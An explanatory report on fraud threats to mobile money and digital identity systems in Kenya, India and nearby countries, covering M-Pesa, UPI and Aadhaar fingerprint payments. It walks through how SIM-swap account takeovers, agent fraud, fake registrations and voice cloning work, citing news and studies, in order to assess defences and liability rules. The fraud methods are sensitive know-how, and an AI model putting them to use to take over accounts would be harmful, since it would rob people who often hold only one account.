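# AI-enabled threats to mobile money and digital identity in leapfrogging economies

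## Countries that adopted mobile money and digital identity before banks and paper records

A country leapfrogs when it adopts a newer technology without having built the older one. The usual example in finance is Kenya. In 2006 only 19 per cent of Kenyans had a bank account and the country had 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people, according to *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's case study of the central bank's decisions. M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, opened in 2007, and in less than two years it had more customers than all the country's banks combined. India did something comparable with identity. Many Indian adults had no birth certificate, and from 2010 the country gave residents numbers tied to their fingerprints, irises and faces.

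Mobile money and digital identity systems now handle wages, school fees and welfare payments, which has attracted fraudsters. AI gives them cheaper ways to write, speak and forge, including deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person or recording. The defence against them is trust infrastructure, the systems and institutions that let strangers rely on an identity or a payment, such as credentials, checks, records, liability rules and redress. Countries that moved to digital payments through banks already had much of this infrastructure. History partly supports the common worry that leapfrogging economies adopted digital payments without it, and so are more exposed to AI-assisted fraud than richer countries.

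### M-Pesa and the path of a payment

M-Pesa started as a way to repay small loans. Hughes and Lonie, who ran the project for Vodafone, the British telecoms group that part-owned the Kenyan operator Safaricom, describe its origins in *M-PESA* (2007). Vodafone won nearly £1 million from a British government development fund and matched it. In October 2005 the team began a trial with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers of Faulu, a Kenyan microfinance lender. The borrowers soon found other uses for the service. Businesses paid each other, some of the larger ones left their takings in it overnight because the banks shut before the shops did, and one woman sent her husband the bus fare home after a robbery. For the national launch on 1 March 2007 (Safaricom, *Annual Report and Financial Statements*, 2025), the team dropped loan repayment and sold the service as a way to send money home.

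The first agents were airtime dealers, whose shops were already spread across the country. An agent is a shopkeeper or other person who exchanges cash for electronic balance and often helps customers use the service. Hughes and Lonie recall that shop assistants were at first reluctant to hand out cash from the till just because they had received a text message, and that several assistants would share one phone and its "not-so-secret PIN". Before the launch, the team gave each assistant a separate login.

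Services of this kind are now called mobile money. Customers hold an account with a phone-based provider, do not need a bank account, and are served by cash agents. An app that only gives access to an ordinary bank account is called mobile banking.

In an example adapted from Hughes and Lonie, a shopkeeper in Meru owes 7,000 shillings (about $100 in 2007) to a supplier in Nyeri, nearly 100 miles away. Before any customer arrives, the agent in Meru has deposited, say, 50,000 shillings of their own cash in a bank account that a trustee holds for M-Pesa users, and Safaricom has credited the agent's phone with 50,000 shillings of e-money. Agents call this e-money their float.

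1. The shopkeeper, who has already registered with Safaricom, gives the agent 7,000 in notes. The agent sends 7,000 of e-money to the shopkeeper's account, whose identifier is simply the phone number. The agent now has 43,000 of float and 7,000 more in the till.
2. The shopkeeper opens the M-Pesa menu on the phone and enters the supplier's number, the amount and a PIN. Safaricom's system takes 7,000 from one account, adds it to the other and texts both people.
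3. The supplier goes to an agent in Nyeri and asks for a withdrawal, again with a PIN. The e-money passes to that agent, whose float rises by 7,000, and the agent counts out the notes.

Apart from fees, the balance in the trust account has not changed. Cash changed hands in each town, but none travelled between them; Safaricom only updated its ledger. No bank employee saw either customer, so the security of the payment depended on a phone number, a PIN, two shops and the identity check at registration. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require providers to carry out such checks before they open an account or register a SIM card. The checks can be loose in practice. Agadagba, Kilasara and colleagues (2026) review earlier fieldwork in *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* and note that some users prefer agents who are lax about the checks, and that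 others register accounts with someone else's identity document.

### Aadhaar and UPI

India's government set up an identity authority in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the software company Infosys, partly to remove duplicate and invented names from welfare rolls. In September 2010 the authority issued the first Aadhaar number, a twelve-digit national identity number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a face photograph. At enrolment, a central computer compares the new biometrics with everyone else's, so that one person cannot easily obtain two numbers. People with no papers could enrol on the word of an approved introducer, but most applicants showed an existing document such as a ration card or voter card, so Aadhaar rests partly on the paper records it supposedly bypassed.

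To verify someone, a bank or ration shop sends their Aadhaar number and either a fingerprint or a one-time code (a short code, usually sent by text message, that approves a login or payment) to the authority's servers, which return a yes or a no. This made know-your-customer (KYC) checks cheap. From 2014 the government used it in a campaign that opened basic bank accounts for hundreds of millions of people. The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS) let them withdraw cash from those accounts at a village agent with an Aadhaar number and a biometric. Fraudsters later targeted the AePS fingerprint check.

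India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone, followed in 2016. It belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India, a company owned by banks. A user installs an app, which confirms the phone number by sending a text from the SIM card, then links a bank account registered to that number and sets a PIN. To pay, the user enters or scans the recipient's address and types the PIN. The central switch then instructs the payer's bank to debit the amount and the recipient's bank to credit it, all within seconds. In November 2016 the government abruptly withdrew most of the country's banknotes from use, which pushed many people towards digital payment. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) cites more than 20 billion UPI transactions in August 2025, worth 24.85 trillion rupees. The average transaction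 was therefore about 1,240 rupees, or roughly $14.

Kenya bypassed banks, while India brought people into banks but bypassed branches, payment cards and much of the paperwork. India's Aadhaar and UPI have since become the standard examples of digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which public and private services are built. According to Storchi, more than 100 countries have launched fast payment systems. In Brazil, 96 per cent of adults used the central bank's system, Pix, in 2024. About 4.4 billion people worldwide have an official digital credential that works remotely, and 3.3 billion have none.

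### The scale of mobile money

Storchi's figures come from the GSMA, the association of mobile operators, which surveys providers every year and estimates figures for the rest. In 2025 the world had 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts, of which 593 million were active in a given month, and users made 125 billion transactions worth $2.1 trillion. The number of active accounts better indicates how many people depend on the service, since nearly three-quarters of registered accounts are inactive in any month and one person may hold several. Sub-Saharan Africa had 341 million of the active accounts and about two-thirds of the transaction value, while South Asia had 110 million active accounts. Of the 30 million registered agents, 11 million were active each month, and agents took in $430 billion in cash.

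In 2024, almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had mobile money as their only formal financial account, including one in five adults in sub-Saharan Africa. If a thief empties such an account, its owner has no other formal account to fall back on.

In Kenya, M-Pesa alone had 35.82 million monthly users and 298,890 agents in the year to March 2025. Safaricom reports 37.15 billion transactions that year worth 38.29 trillion shillings, an average of about 1,030 shillings ($8) each. Agents may become less important there. Kajilwa reports in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money* that Kenya's mobile money transactions fell 30 per cent in 2025 as people moved from agents to other ways of paying.

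### Which safeguards the newer systems left out

Older banking systems protected customers in several ways. Branch staff saw customers in person and could check their paper identity records. Credit files showed whether a borrower had a credit history. Chargebacks let a cardholder's bank pull a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank, and liability limits capped what customers could lose when a thief used their account. Deposit insurance repaid savers if the bank failed, and an ombudsman settled complaints without a court case. Only some of these protections have counterparts in the newer systems.

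| Older safeguard | Kenya's mobile money | India's Aadhaar and UPI |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | Agents took their place | Bank agents and phone apps alongside branches |
| Paper identity records | Still in use: national identity card at registration | Biometrics took over much of their role |
| Credit files | Phone and wallet records stand in for them in mobile lending | Credit bureaus already existed, with thin coverage of the poor |
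| Chargebacks | No equivalent; a reversal works only while the money is still there | No equivalent for transfers to a person that the customer approved |
| Liability limits | None yet; compensation guidelines due by the end of 2026 | Central bank rules since 2017, for payments the customer did not make |
| Deposit insurance | Trust accounts from the start; insurance cover later, of uncertain value | Ordinary bank cover, since the money stays in a bank |
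| Ombudsman | None for payments | Already existed for banks; covers digital payments since 2019 |

Kenya's central bank set safeguards for customers' money before M-Pesa launched. Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006, seven months before the launch, and the bank asked for more information and a plan for managing risk. In January 2007 the bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking, because customers kept control of their money, nobody lent it out and it earned no interest. The money sat in a pooled trust account that Safaricom could not use to fund its business. In February the bank issued a letter of no objection, on conditions that included protecting customers against fraud and loss, guarding against money laundering and keeping records for the regulator. Safaricom then had to file monthly returns. This account comes from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion case study,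 which relied heavily on the central bank's cooperation and tends to take its side.

That study identifies Consult Hyperion, the firm that audited the platform, as the developer of the M-Pesa software, whereas Hughes and Lonie credit the software to another company, Sagentia. If the study is right, the firm that built the system also did its main technical review.

The central bank also had no clear legal power over a payment service run by a phone company. Parliament granted that power in the National Payment System Act of 2011, four years after the launch, when the service already had many millions of customers. Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026) reports that a draft bill to replace the Act went out for comment in September 2026.

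Sources conflict on whether Kenya's deposit insurance protects mobile money users. Defina, Van Roosebeke and Manga (2021), one of whom worked at the country's deposit insurer, explain in *E-Money and Deposit Insurance in Kenya* that providers must back every shilling of e-money one for one with bank balances or government securities. If a bank holding the trust money fails, each user is covered for up to 500,000 shillings, more than the 300,000 an M-Pesa account could then hold. The insurer's guide, KDIC's *Is your bank deposit protected?*, also lists trust accounts among the deposits it covers. Yet a more recent Mwanaspoti article, *State considers insurance for loss of M-Pesa deposits*, quotes the same insurer as saying that the exclusion of mobile money users leaves much of the population vulnerable. The article also cites a bankers' association study, which found that insurance on a pooled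 account would repay only a small fraction of the money in it.

The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the cover exists in law but might not work in an emergency. Defina and colleagues concede that the insurer struggled to get up-to-date data on who held what, which it needs to repay customers. If Safaricom itself failed, there would be no insurance, and Defina and colleagues expected the trust accounts to be drawn into the insolvency.

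These protections all concern the failure of a company, and protection against theft came much later. The 2007 letter told Safaricom to guard customers against fraud but did not specify who would bear the losses. Nearly two decades later, the central bank still described the lack of a clear route to redress as a critical gap and promised compensation guidelines for fraud victims by the end of 2026, according to Radio Generation's *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*. A notice from Kenya's Capital Markets Authority (2026) invited comments until April on a draft consumer protection framework that covers complaints handling.

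In nearly every country, including rich ones, payment products normally arrive before protections for their users. American card issuers mailed out millions of unsolicited credit cards in the 1960s, but Congress did not cap cardholders' liability for unauthorised use at $50 until 1970. British banks introduced instant transfers in 2008 but did not begin checking the payee's name against the account until 2020. Criminals exploited that gap for years, and compulsory reimbursement came even later. Leapfrogging countries differ because so many of their users have only one account, and because their rules on who bears the loss from theft are still thin or new.

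### What a fraudster stands to gain

Whether such gaps attract fraud is partly a matter of arithmetic. A fraudster's profit can be written as

**profit = n·(p·L·(1−r) − c) − F**

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *L* the amount taken when it does, *r* the share that somebody blocks or recovers, *c* the cost of each attempt and *F* the fixed cost of setting up. An attempt is worth making only if *p·L·(1−r)* exceeds *c*, so the smallest sum worth stealing is *c/(p·(1−r))*.

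A hypothetical example shows why the cost of a fraud attempt matters where balances are small. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds and victims recover a tenth of their losses. If an attempt costs 50 shillings, mostly in a caller's time, the smallest target worth pursuing is about 5,600 shillings, several times the average M-Pesa payment. If the cost falls to 5 shillings, the threshold drops to about 560, and poorer people become profitable targets. If the payment system could then block or recover 90 per cent of stolen money instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 5,000.

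Profit also depends on the number of attempts. If each theft is 1,030 shillings, the average M-Pesa payment, each attempt earns a little over 4 shillings on average at the lower cost and with the original 10 per cent recovery. A fraudster who has spent 100,000 shillings on equipment would then need some 23,000 attempts to earn that back. Someone making 100 calls a day would take close to eight months, while software could do it in days.

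AI affects *c* and *n* most directly, because it replaces the labour of writing, calling and translating. It can also raise *p* with a message in the victim's own language or a convincing voice. It could raise or lower *F*, since it makes software cheaper to write but a good deepfake setup still costs money. Defenders also use AI. Storchi describes M-Pesa in Kenya and Airtel Money in Rwanda using it to flag unusual transactions, which raises *r*.

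The infrastructure mostly affects *L* and *r*, but it also affects *p* by determining what counts as proof of identity. If a text message is enough, a fraudster can receive the victim's one-time codes through a SIM swap, which moves the victim's phone number to a SIM card the fraudster controls. If the proof is a face or fingerprint, much depends on the liveness check, which tests whether the biometric comes from a living person who is present rather than from a copy. Weak KYC lowers *c* because it lets fraudsters open accounts for synthetic identities, which are fake people assembled from real and invented data. These accounts can serve as mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. Each quick transfer through a mule account, and each cash withdrawal at the end, lowers *r*. Balance limits reduce *L*, but less than they seem to, because many wallets now offer loans. In 2024,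 32 per cent of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile money provider, and a thief who controls such an account may be able to borrow in the owner's name.

Refund rules have tended to cover unauthorised fraud, in which the thief makes the payment, before authorised fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making it. Victims who entered the PIN themselves therefore often recover less.

The formula's terms are not independent, since a fraudster who sends a million identical messages is easier to detect than one who sends a hundred. It also has no separate term for the risk of prison. It measures the criminal's gain rather than the victim's harm, which can be far larger than the sum stolen if the victim has only one account.

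An AI governance framework is a law, standard or company policy that sets duties for those who build or use AI. It can change *c* and *p*, for example by making voice cloning harder to obtain. *L* and *r* depend mostly on payment law, telecoms rules about replacing SIM cards, and how fast an operator freezes an account after a complaint.

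## How mobile money accounts are taken over through the phone number and the agent

When the shopkeeper in Meru paid the supplier in Nyeri, M-Pesa identified them both by phone number alone. This helped the service spread, because almost anyone who wanted it already had a number or could get one cheaply. But the operator controls the number and can move it to another SIM card at a customer's request, and thieves have learned to make such requests themselves. They also exploit agents, who see customers' phones, identity cards and sometimes their PINs.

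### One number with three jobs

A bank customer typically has an account number, a card or password, and a branch that can help if either goes missing. In mobile money, the phone number largely fills all three roles. Senders type it to direct a payment. It is also part of the login, because the payment menu opens the account linked to the SIM card in use. Customers who forget their PIN usually receive a code by text to set a new one. Whoever controls the number can therefore open the account's payment menu and usually reset the PIN needed to use it.

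Many banks text one-time codes to the same phone number and call it about suspicious payments. Wambugu (2024) notes in *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies*, a study for the GSMA, that fraudsters can guess valid numbers because operators issue them in sequence.

The weak point is the link between the phone number and the SIM card. Each SIM holds a secret key that lets the network verify its identity, and the operator's database records which SIM is assigned to which number. To replace a lost SIM, an employee changes that record. The old SIM stops working, and the new one takes over the number with a valid key of its own. Operators routinely do this for honest customers who have lost or broken their phones.

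### From a phone call to an empty wallet

A SIM swap uses the same procedure. Published accounts describe roughly this sequence.

1. The thief collects personal details such as an identity number, a date of birth and recent transactions. Wambugu describes callers who pose as customer support and offer to fix a technical fault. Kenyan police arrested a woman in September 2026 whom they accuse of posing as a registration worker for the national health scheme to collect details for SIM swaps, as Kariuki reports in *How fake SHA registration was used to target mobile money users*.
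2. The thief asks the operator for a replacement card. A false identity document and the right answers may deceive the staff. Alternatively, an employee may be in on the scheme, and supply the customer's data or skip the checks.
3. The operator moves the number to the new card. The victim's phone loses service, and calls and texts start reaching the thief.
4. The thief obtains the PIN, if the victim has not already given it away in the first call. M-Pesa customers activate an account and choose a PIN with a code called a start key, and Safaricom counts the issuing of unauthorised start keys among its staff's offences, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise*. If the target is a bank account, the one-time code simply arrives by text. Wambugu also describes a bank ringing the number to check a transfer, and the thief confirming it in the customer's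 name.
5. The thief sends the balance to other accounts or withdraws it at an agent, and may then borrow in the victim's name.

An empty mobile money wallet can still be worth stealing if it comes with an overdraft. M-Pesa's overdraft, Fuliza, lets customers complete a payment when they have run out of money, and it had 18.1 million borrowers by March 2026, according to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026).

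Victims may be slow to realise what has happened, because a dead line looks like a network fault. One Kenyan woman moved to the United States in January 2019 and signed up for a Safaricom service that keeps a line active while its owner is away. On 24 May 2024 her line and her M-Pesa account both stopped working, and she lost 450,500 shillings (about $3,500). Police arrested a suspect two years later, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

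A thief who steals a phone gets the number without the operator's help. In August 2025 many Ugandans complained on X, under the hashtag #StopAirtelTheft, about money missing from Airtel Money accounts. *A software security review on Uganda's Mobile Money Services* (Nsengiyumva, 2025) analysed 3,357 of the posts. One user lost 1.1 million Ugandan shillings (about $300) within minutes of a phone theft. Another replaced a stolen SIM within hours, but by then had lost 800,000 shillings and been left with a 100,000-shilling loan. Victims asked how the thieves had got past the PIN, and some suspected Airtel's staff. Airtel's mobile money chief apologised to affected customers and promised a security review. The posts come from a campaign against one company and nobody checked them, so they cannot show how common such thefts are or who was responsible.

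### What a basic phone cannot check

Many customers use mobile money through USSD, a system of text menus opened by dialling a short code. It works without the internet and on the cheapest phones. Basic phones made up more than 40 per cent of the Kenyan market, according to *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues, 2024).

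A smartphone app can store a secret key on the handset, so a thief with the victim's number and PIN still lacks the key. It can also check whether the handset is new to the account and ask for the owner's fingerprint or face. USSD offers none of this, because the phone only displays text and sends back what the user types. Requiring an app for large payments would shut out many of the people mobile money was meant to reach.

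The operator can, however, detect from its network that a number has moved to a different SIM card, and usually that the handset has changed too. A wallet provider could therefore treat a transfer made an hour after a swap as suspicious, even on the cheapest phone.

*Beyond SSO* (Adewusi, Msagusa et al., 2025) proposes strengthening USSD logins for government services with a session token, a temporary credential that the server ties to each login. The paper lists SIM swaps among the threats and notes that people in the region often share phones and tell relatives their PINs. But its security analysis assumes that an attacker cannot obtain both the SIM and the PIN. A successful SIM swap often gives the thief both, and the server would then issue the thief a valid token. The token protects a session after login, so it does little for a victim whose login has already been stolen.

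### The agent behind the counter

Agents' work can give attackers a different way to take over accounts, because agents check customers' identity cards and write down each transaction. An earlier study by Sowon's group, *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023), drew on 72 interviews, half in Kenya and half in Tanzania. Users and agents had worked around the system's limitations by changing who took part in a transaction or how it was done, which created new risks.

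Many customers have sensible reasons for sharing their phones or PINs. A person who cannot read the menu hands the phone to the agent, and an interviewee from Pakistan told Wambugu that customers there do this. Someone too ill to travel sends a relative with the phone and the PIN. A dishonest agent who is handed a phone can make an extra transfer and delete the confirmation message before giving it back. Agents can also watch a customer type the PIN, or sell the names and numbers in their transaction books to people planning a SIM swap.

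Only 7 per cent of respondents to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) had used just one agent. Customers may trust the shopkeeper they know, but each additional agent is another person who may see their details.

Where agents also register SIM cards, a dishonest agent can obtain lines in other people's names. Wambugu describes an agent who takes a customer's fingerprint, pretends that the registration has failed, repeats it with other numbers and keeps several extra lines in the customer's name. In August 2026 Ugandan police raided a building in Kampala and found new SIM cards from three networks, fingerprint scanners, other people's identity cards and registration books belonging to Airtel and MTN. Police had not yet established whether the three suspects were authorised dealers, according to Uganda Online's *Police Nab Suspects in Illegal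 SIM Card Registration Scheme* (2026).

Falsely registered lines also help agents cheat the operator. Operators pay a commission on deposits and withdrawals, so an agent can circulate the same money through invented customers and collect a commission each time. Safaricom recovered 953 million shillings (over $7 million) linked to inflated agent commissions in the year to March 2026, according to *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases* (Wakoba, 2026). The same lines can later serve as mule accounts for other thefts.

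Fraudsters also target agents. They visit shops posing as the provider's inspectors, copy details from the transaction book and later ring the agent or the customers. Shopkeepers also lose money to false reversals, in which a customer pays, takes the goods and then asks the provider to cancel the payment. The faster providers grant reversals to people who really did type the wrong number, the easier this fraud becomes. One of the Ugandan complainants had been told to negotiate with the person who had reversed the payment.

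Wambugu's study, published in March 2024, is a useful record of how the industry saw the problem then. It sorts fraud into impersonation, insider fraud, agent fraud and cyber fraud, and warns that a single theft often combines several of these. In its survey of people working in the industry, 90 per cent named identity fraud among the most common schemes, 88 per cent social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or money), 87 per cent insider fraud and 79 per cent SIM swaps. Ninety-four per cent said that the cases they met most often involved both insiders and outsiders. The exact percentages imply only about 50 respondents, in 34 countries, and they reflect professional impressions, not counts of cases. The study's taxonomy includes fraudulent phone calls and synthetic identities but not cloned voices.

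Sowon and colleagues redesigned deposits and withdrawals so that the customer's personal information goes to the mobile money provider and the agent never sees it. Biometrics replace the agent's inspection of the identity card, and customers get a safer way to send someone else in their place. The team had 32 users and 15 agents in Nairobi act out transactions under the new procedures, and then interviewed them.

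Both groups generally preferred the new versions. They liked the speed of the biometric check, the better privacy and the protection for customers who send a relative in their place. This suggests that safer procedures need not be slower or less popular. But a role play with 47 people, none of whom had their own money at stake, cannot show whether fraud would fall. The researchers also concluded that the designs needed more work before deployment. Biometric checks would also make the provider's records more attractive to thieves, including those on its own staff.

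### Safaricom's dismissals and the Fuliza scheme

Safaricom publishes more about its own staff than many companies do. The table combines its yearly figures, as reported in The EastAfrican's *Safaricom axes 28 staff in fraud war* (2021), Ngugi's *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud* (2022), Techweez (2023), TechCabal and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025).

| Year to March | Employees dismissed over fraud | SIM-swap cases investigated |
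|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28 | 4 |
| 2022 | 24 | 10 |
| 2023 | 33 | 14 |
| 2024 | 95 | 11 |
| 2025 | 113 | 47 |

The 113 dismissals were not necessarily all for M-Pesa theft, although newspapers often present them that way. Safaricom's definition of fraud also covers inflated overtime claims, missing stock and the misuse of loyalty points, as well as SIM swaps and collusion with outsiders. Better detection or a stricter policy may also explain part of the jump from 33 to 95. The company reported only seven of the 113 cases to the police, according to People Daily. The following year it dismissed 118 people and referred 14 cases, Wakoba reports. Employees who expect to be fired if caught, but probably not prosecuted, may still find a bribe tempting.

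Safaricom's supporters also cite a rate of 40 fraudulent swaps in every 750,000, or one in 18,750. Arekahme's *Safaricom Cuts SIM Swap Fraud to Record Low* attributes this to stricter identity checks and AI-based detection. The low rate explains why the company claims to have the problem under control. However, it counts only the swaps that Safaricom recognised as fraudulent, and SIM-swap investigations rose from 11 to 47 in the year after the company announced the rate.

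The rate also leaves out fraudulently registered lines, which suspects used in one of Kenya's largest known mobile money frauds. Police say that in January 2022 more than 123,000 new phone numbers were used to sign up for Fuliza and take loans. The Star (2023) reports that the suspects had registered the SIM cards with fraudulently generated identity numbers. According to Citizen Digital's *Revealed*, detectives believed that the alleged ringleader had access to the database of the National Registration Bureau, which issues Kenya's identity cards, and that he sold the registered SIM cards to seven accomplices.

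The group allegedly borrowed small sums and repaid them to raise the credit scores of the invented customers, then borrowed more and switched off or abandoned the lines. According to Connecting Africa's *Safaricom falls victim to $4M SIM card fraud*, they had registered some of the lines as Safaricom agents so they could disguise the money as an agent's float and move it into personal bank accounts. The total was about 500 million shillings, or roughly 4,000 shillings a line if every line was used.

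Fuliza's managers noticed that far more people than usual were borrowing and that they were not repaying, but the case did not reach the police's banking fraud unit until August 2022, seven months after the surge. The arrests followed in February 2023.

In the profit formula, this fraud had a small *L* and a very large *n*, and it predated the current generation of AI tools. It reached that scale because the fraudsters had access to identity records and the registration process accepted tens of thousands of false customers. Since the borrowers did not exist, the immediate loss fell on the lenders. In other cases the thief registers a line in a real person's name, and that person first hears of the loan from a debt collector.

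### Cloned voices and forged papers

AI makes it cheaper to collect the personal details used in a takeover, since software can write the messages and make the calls. It helps much less when the thief has to bribe an employee or go to a counter in person. Its effect on SIM swaps therefore depends heavily on how much an operator lets customers do remotely.

Voice checks are the clearest vulnerability. Sowon and colleagues describe Jitambulishe, a Safaricom service that recognises customers by voice and lets them reset a PIN. A thief who already controlled the number and had a recording of the owner could, in principle, use a cloned voice to reset the PIN without an insider's help. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain by playing an AI-generated copy of his voice over the phone, though he had a good sample of his voice and the other details the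 bank asked for. It is not publicly known whether Jitambulishe would resist the same attack.

A cloned voice could also deceive a call-centre clerk, but a clerk who has never spoken to the customer doesn't know what the customer sounds like. The thief therefore mostly needs the right answers and a caller of plausible age and accent, which many human accomplices can supply. Voice cloning would matter more if one thief wanted to impersonate hundreds of customers.

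Forged documents predate AI, and Safaricom already lists fake identity papers among the forms of identity theft it investigates. Image generators can produce a convincing picture of an identity card at almost no cost. These pictures are less useful at a counter, where the clerk handles the physical card and can check its number against the government's register. The risk is greater where a company accepts a photograph, as many do when customers open accounts remotely.

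Evidence from recent cases points mostly to older methods. Safaricom named social engineering as the leading threat to its customers in the year to March 2026, and in-person deception as the largest part of it, according to Wakoba. K24 Digital's *DCI nab 2 in M-Pesa fraud, seize 5,000 Safaricom SIM cards* (2025) reports that detectives seized the cards from a house in Mumias, in western Kenya, in September 2025. *Four Chinese Nationals in Custody Over SIM-Swap Fraud* (Sakwa, 2026) reports that a year later detectives arrested the four in another SIM-swap case and seized dozens of cards and 1.1 million shillings in cash. Police find SIM cards more easily than software, and a victim may not know a voice was synthetic, so some use of AI probably goes unrecorded. But it would be wrong to describe account takeover in Kenya as an AI problem at present.

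### Defences and the people who bear their cost

The simplest defence is to replace SIM cards only in person, at the operator's own shop, after checking the customer's identity card and fingerprint or face. A thief could not then use a cloned voice and would have to send somebody to a counter, probably in view of a camera, which makes each attempt harder. The rule would not stop a corrupt employee unless a second person also had to approve the change. It is also hard on people who live far from a shop, have lost their identity card along with the phone, or are abroad. The woman in the United States might have kept her money under this rule, but she would have had to fly home to replace a lost SIM card.

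Safaricom subscribers can dial a short code to set a swap lock, which blocks replacement of their SIM anywhere except at the company's own shops. The lock is free, but it protects only customers who have heard of it, and they are probably the least likely to fall for a fraudulent call. Locking every line by default would protect the rest, but the operator would then have to serve many more people at its shops, which may explain why companies prefer to leave the choice to customers.

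Banks can also ask the operator whether a number has recently changed SIM cards. Wambugu cites a 2019 investigation for the security firm Kaspersky, which found that one bank in Mozambique averaged 17 SIM-swap frauds a month. Mozambique's operators then gave banks a way to look up recent swaps, and most banks blocked transactions from any number that had changed cards in the previous 48 hours, after which this kind of fraud fell sharply. The check works with any phone and affects customers only when they replace their SIM card.

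At Safaricom's reported rate, a hold after every swap would inconvenience 18,749 genuine customers for each thief it stopped. If each fraudulent swap took 450,500 shillings, as in the case of the woman abroad, forty of them would cost about 18 million shillings, or 24 shillings for each of the 750,000 swaps. On money alone, a hold is worthwhile only if it costs the average customer less than that, and two days without access to one's only account could easily cost more. This rough estimate leaves out the distress of losing everything, and thieves would presumably attempt more swaps if there were fewer obstacles. But it suggests limiting large transfers and new loans for a couple of days, while still allowing small payments, instead of freezing the account completely.

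In Kenya, Safaricom both handles SIM swaps and runs M-Pesa, so it could apply such a limit without waiting for an alert. The German development institute IDOS (2025) recommends separating mobile money from the phone operators to encourage competition. If governments did so, the new wallet companies would depend on swap alerts as banks do now, and regulators would need to make operators provide them.

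Training agents would also help, but Safaricom trained only 972 of its roughly 300,000 agents in identity checks and ethics in the year to March 2026. It also sent agents 37 awareness broadcasts. Customers constantly receive advice to guard their PINs, but this is of limited use to someone who cannot operate the menu alone.

Operators have little financial reason to do more, because the customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent SIM swap. IDOS recommends making providers liable for losses caused by their own negligence. It would be fairly easy to decide who should pay when an employee had approved a swap without checking an identity card, but much harder when the customer had told a caller the PIN or an agent had watched them type it.

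## Aadhaar and payment by fingerprint

A SIM swap does not work against India's Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), because customers withdraw cash with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, without a phone or a PIN. This suits people who cannot read a menu or who share a phone. MSC's *Frauds the Achilles heel of AePS transactions* (2025) puts the number of users in 2024 at about 400 million, most of them on low or moderate incomes. In February 2026 customers made 86.7 million withdrawals worth 246 billion rupees, or about 2,840 rupees ($32) each, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators*. The system is vulnerable because people leave copies of their fingerprints on the things they touch, and some Indian states also put them online in property records.

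### From a fingertip to a yes or a no

A fingerprint check by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, has five steps.

1. The scanner takes an image of the ridges on the fingertip.
2. Software finds the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, called minutiae, and notes the position and direction of each. A clear print has several dozen.
3. The device encrypts this list of points and sends it to UIDAI with the Aadhaar number.
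4. UIDAI's server looks up the record under that number. It shifts and rotates the new points over the stored ones to find the best fit, and calculates a score from how well they agree.
5. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the server returns a yes and the customer's bank can release the money. Otherwise it returns a no.

Two scans of the same finger never agree exactly, because skin stretches and dries out and part of the fingertip may miss the glass. Two strangers' fingers can also agree at several points by chance. Scores for the same finger therefore overlap with scores for different people's fingers, so any threshold produces both false acceptances and false rejections. The false acceptance rate is the share of comparisons between different people's fingers that score at or above the threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between two scans of the same finger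 that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate.

A cash withdrawal needs only a one-to-one check, which compares the finger with the record for one Aadhaar number. Enrolment needs a one-to-many search, which compares each newcomer with everybody on record to catch people who apply twice. The search is much harder. If two strangers match with probability *ξ*, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of *n* people on record is 1 − (1 − *ξ*)^*n*, which is close to *nξ* while that product is small. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, used this relation to estimate *ξ* from a UIDAI trial in which 0.057 per cent of newcomers falsely matched somebody among 84 million records. That works out at about seven in a trillion for each pair. By August 2025 UIDAI had issued 1.42 billion numbers, according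 to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025). At the same *ξ*, about 1 per cent of newcomers would now falsely match someone.

One fingerprint is not enough to check whether an applicant is already enrolled. If a single finger wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, it would match some 142,000 of the 1.42 billion records. UIDAI therefore searches with fingers and irises together, and an early presentation published by NIST, the American standards institute, argues that this can keep errors low as the database grows. According to The Wire's *'Crooks Exploiting Tech Vulnerabilities in Aadhaar System,' Delhi Police Writes to UIDAI*, police found that some applicants still obtained several Aadhaar numbers by placing their fingers in the wrong slots, for example an index finger where the ring finger should go.

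### Choosing a threshold

UIDAI tested one-to-one fingerprint checks in the field before relying on them, and NIST has also published the results. Each of 3,000 residents tried 27 combinations of scanner and software. On one scanner, the right index finger failed 17.29 per cent of the time, compared with 1.99 per cent for each person's best finger. Averaged over the 14 better combinations, with the threshold set to accept one impostor in 10,000, the best finger failed 4.94 per cent of the time on the first try and 2.47 per cent after three tries.

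If failures were random, three tries would have cut the failure rate from 4.94 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The actual rate was about 200 times higher, so the same people were failing repeatedly. The testers classed 1.87 per cent of residents as unable to authenticate by fingerprint at all. The same share of today's Aadhaar holders would be about 27 million people.

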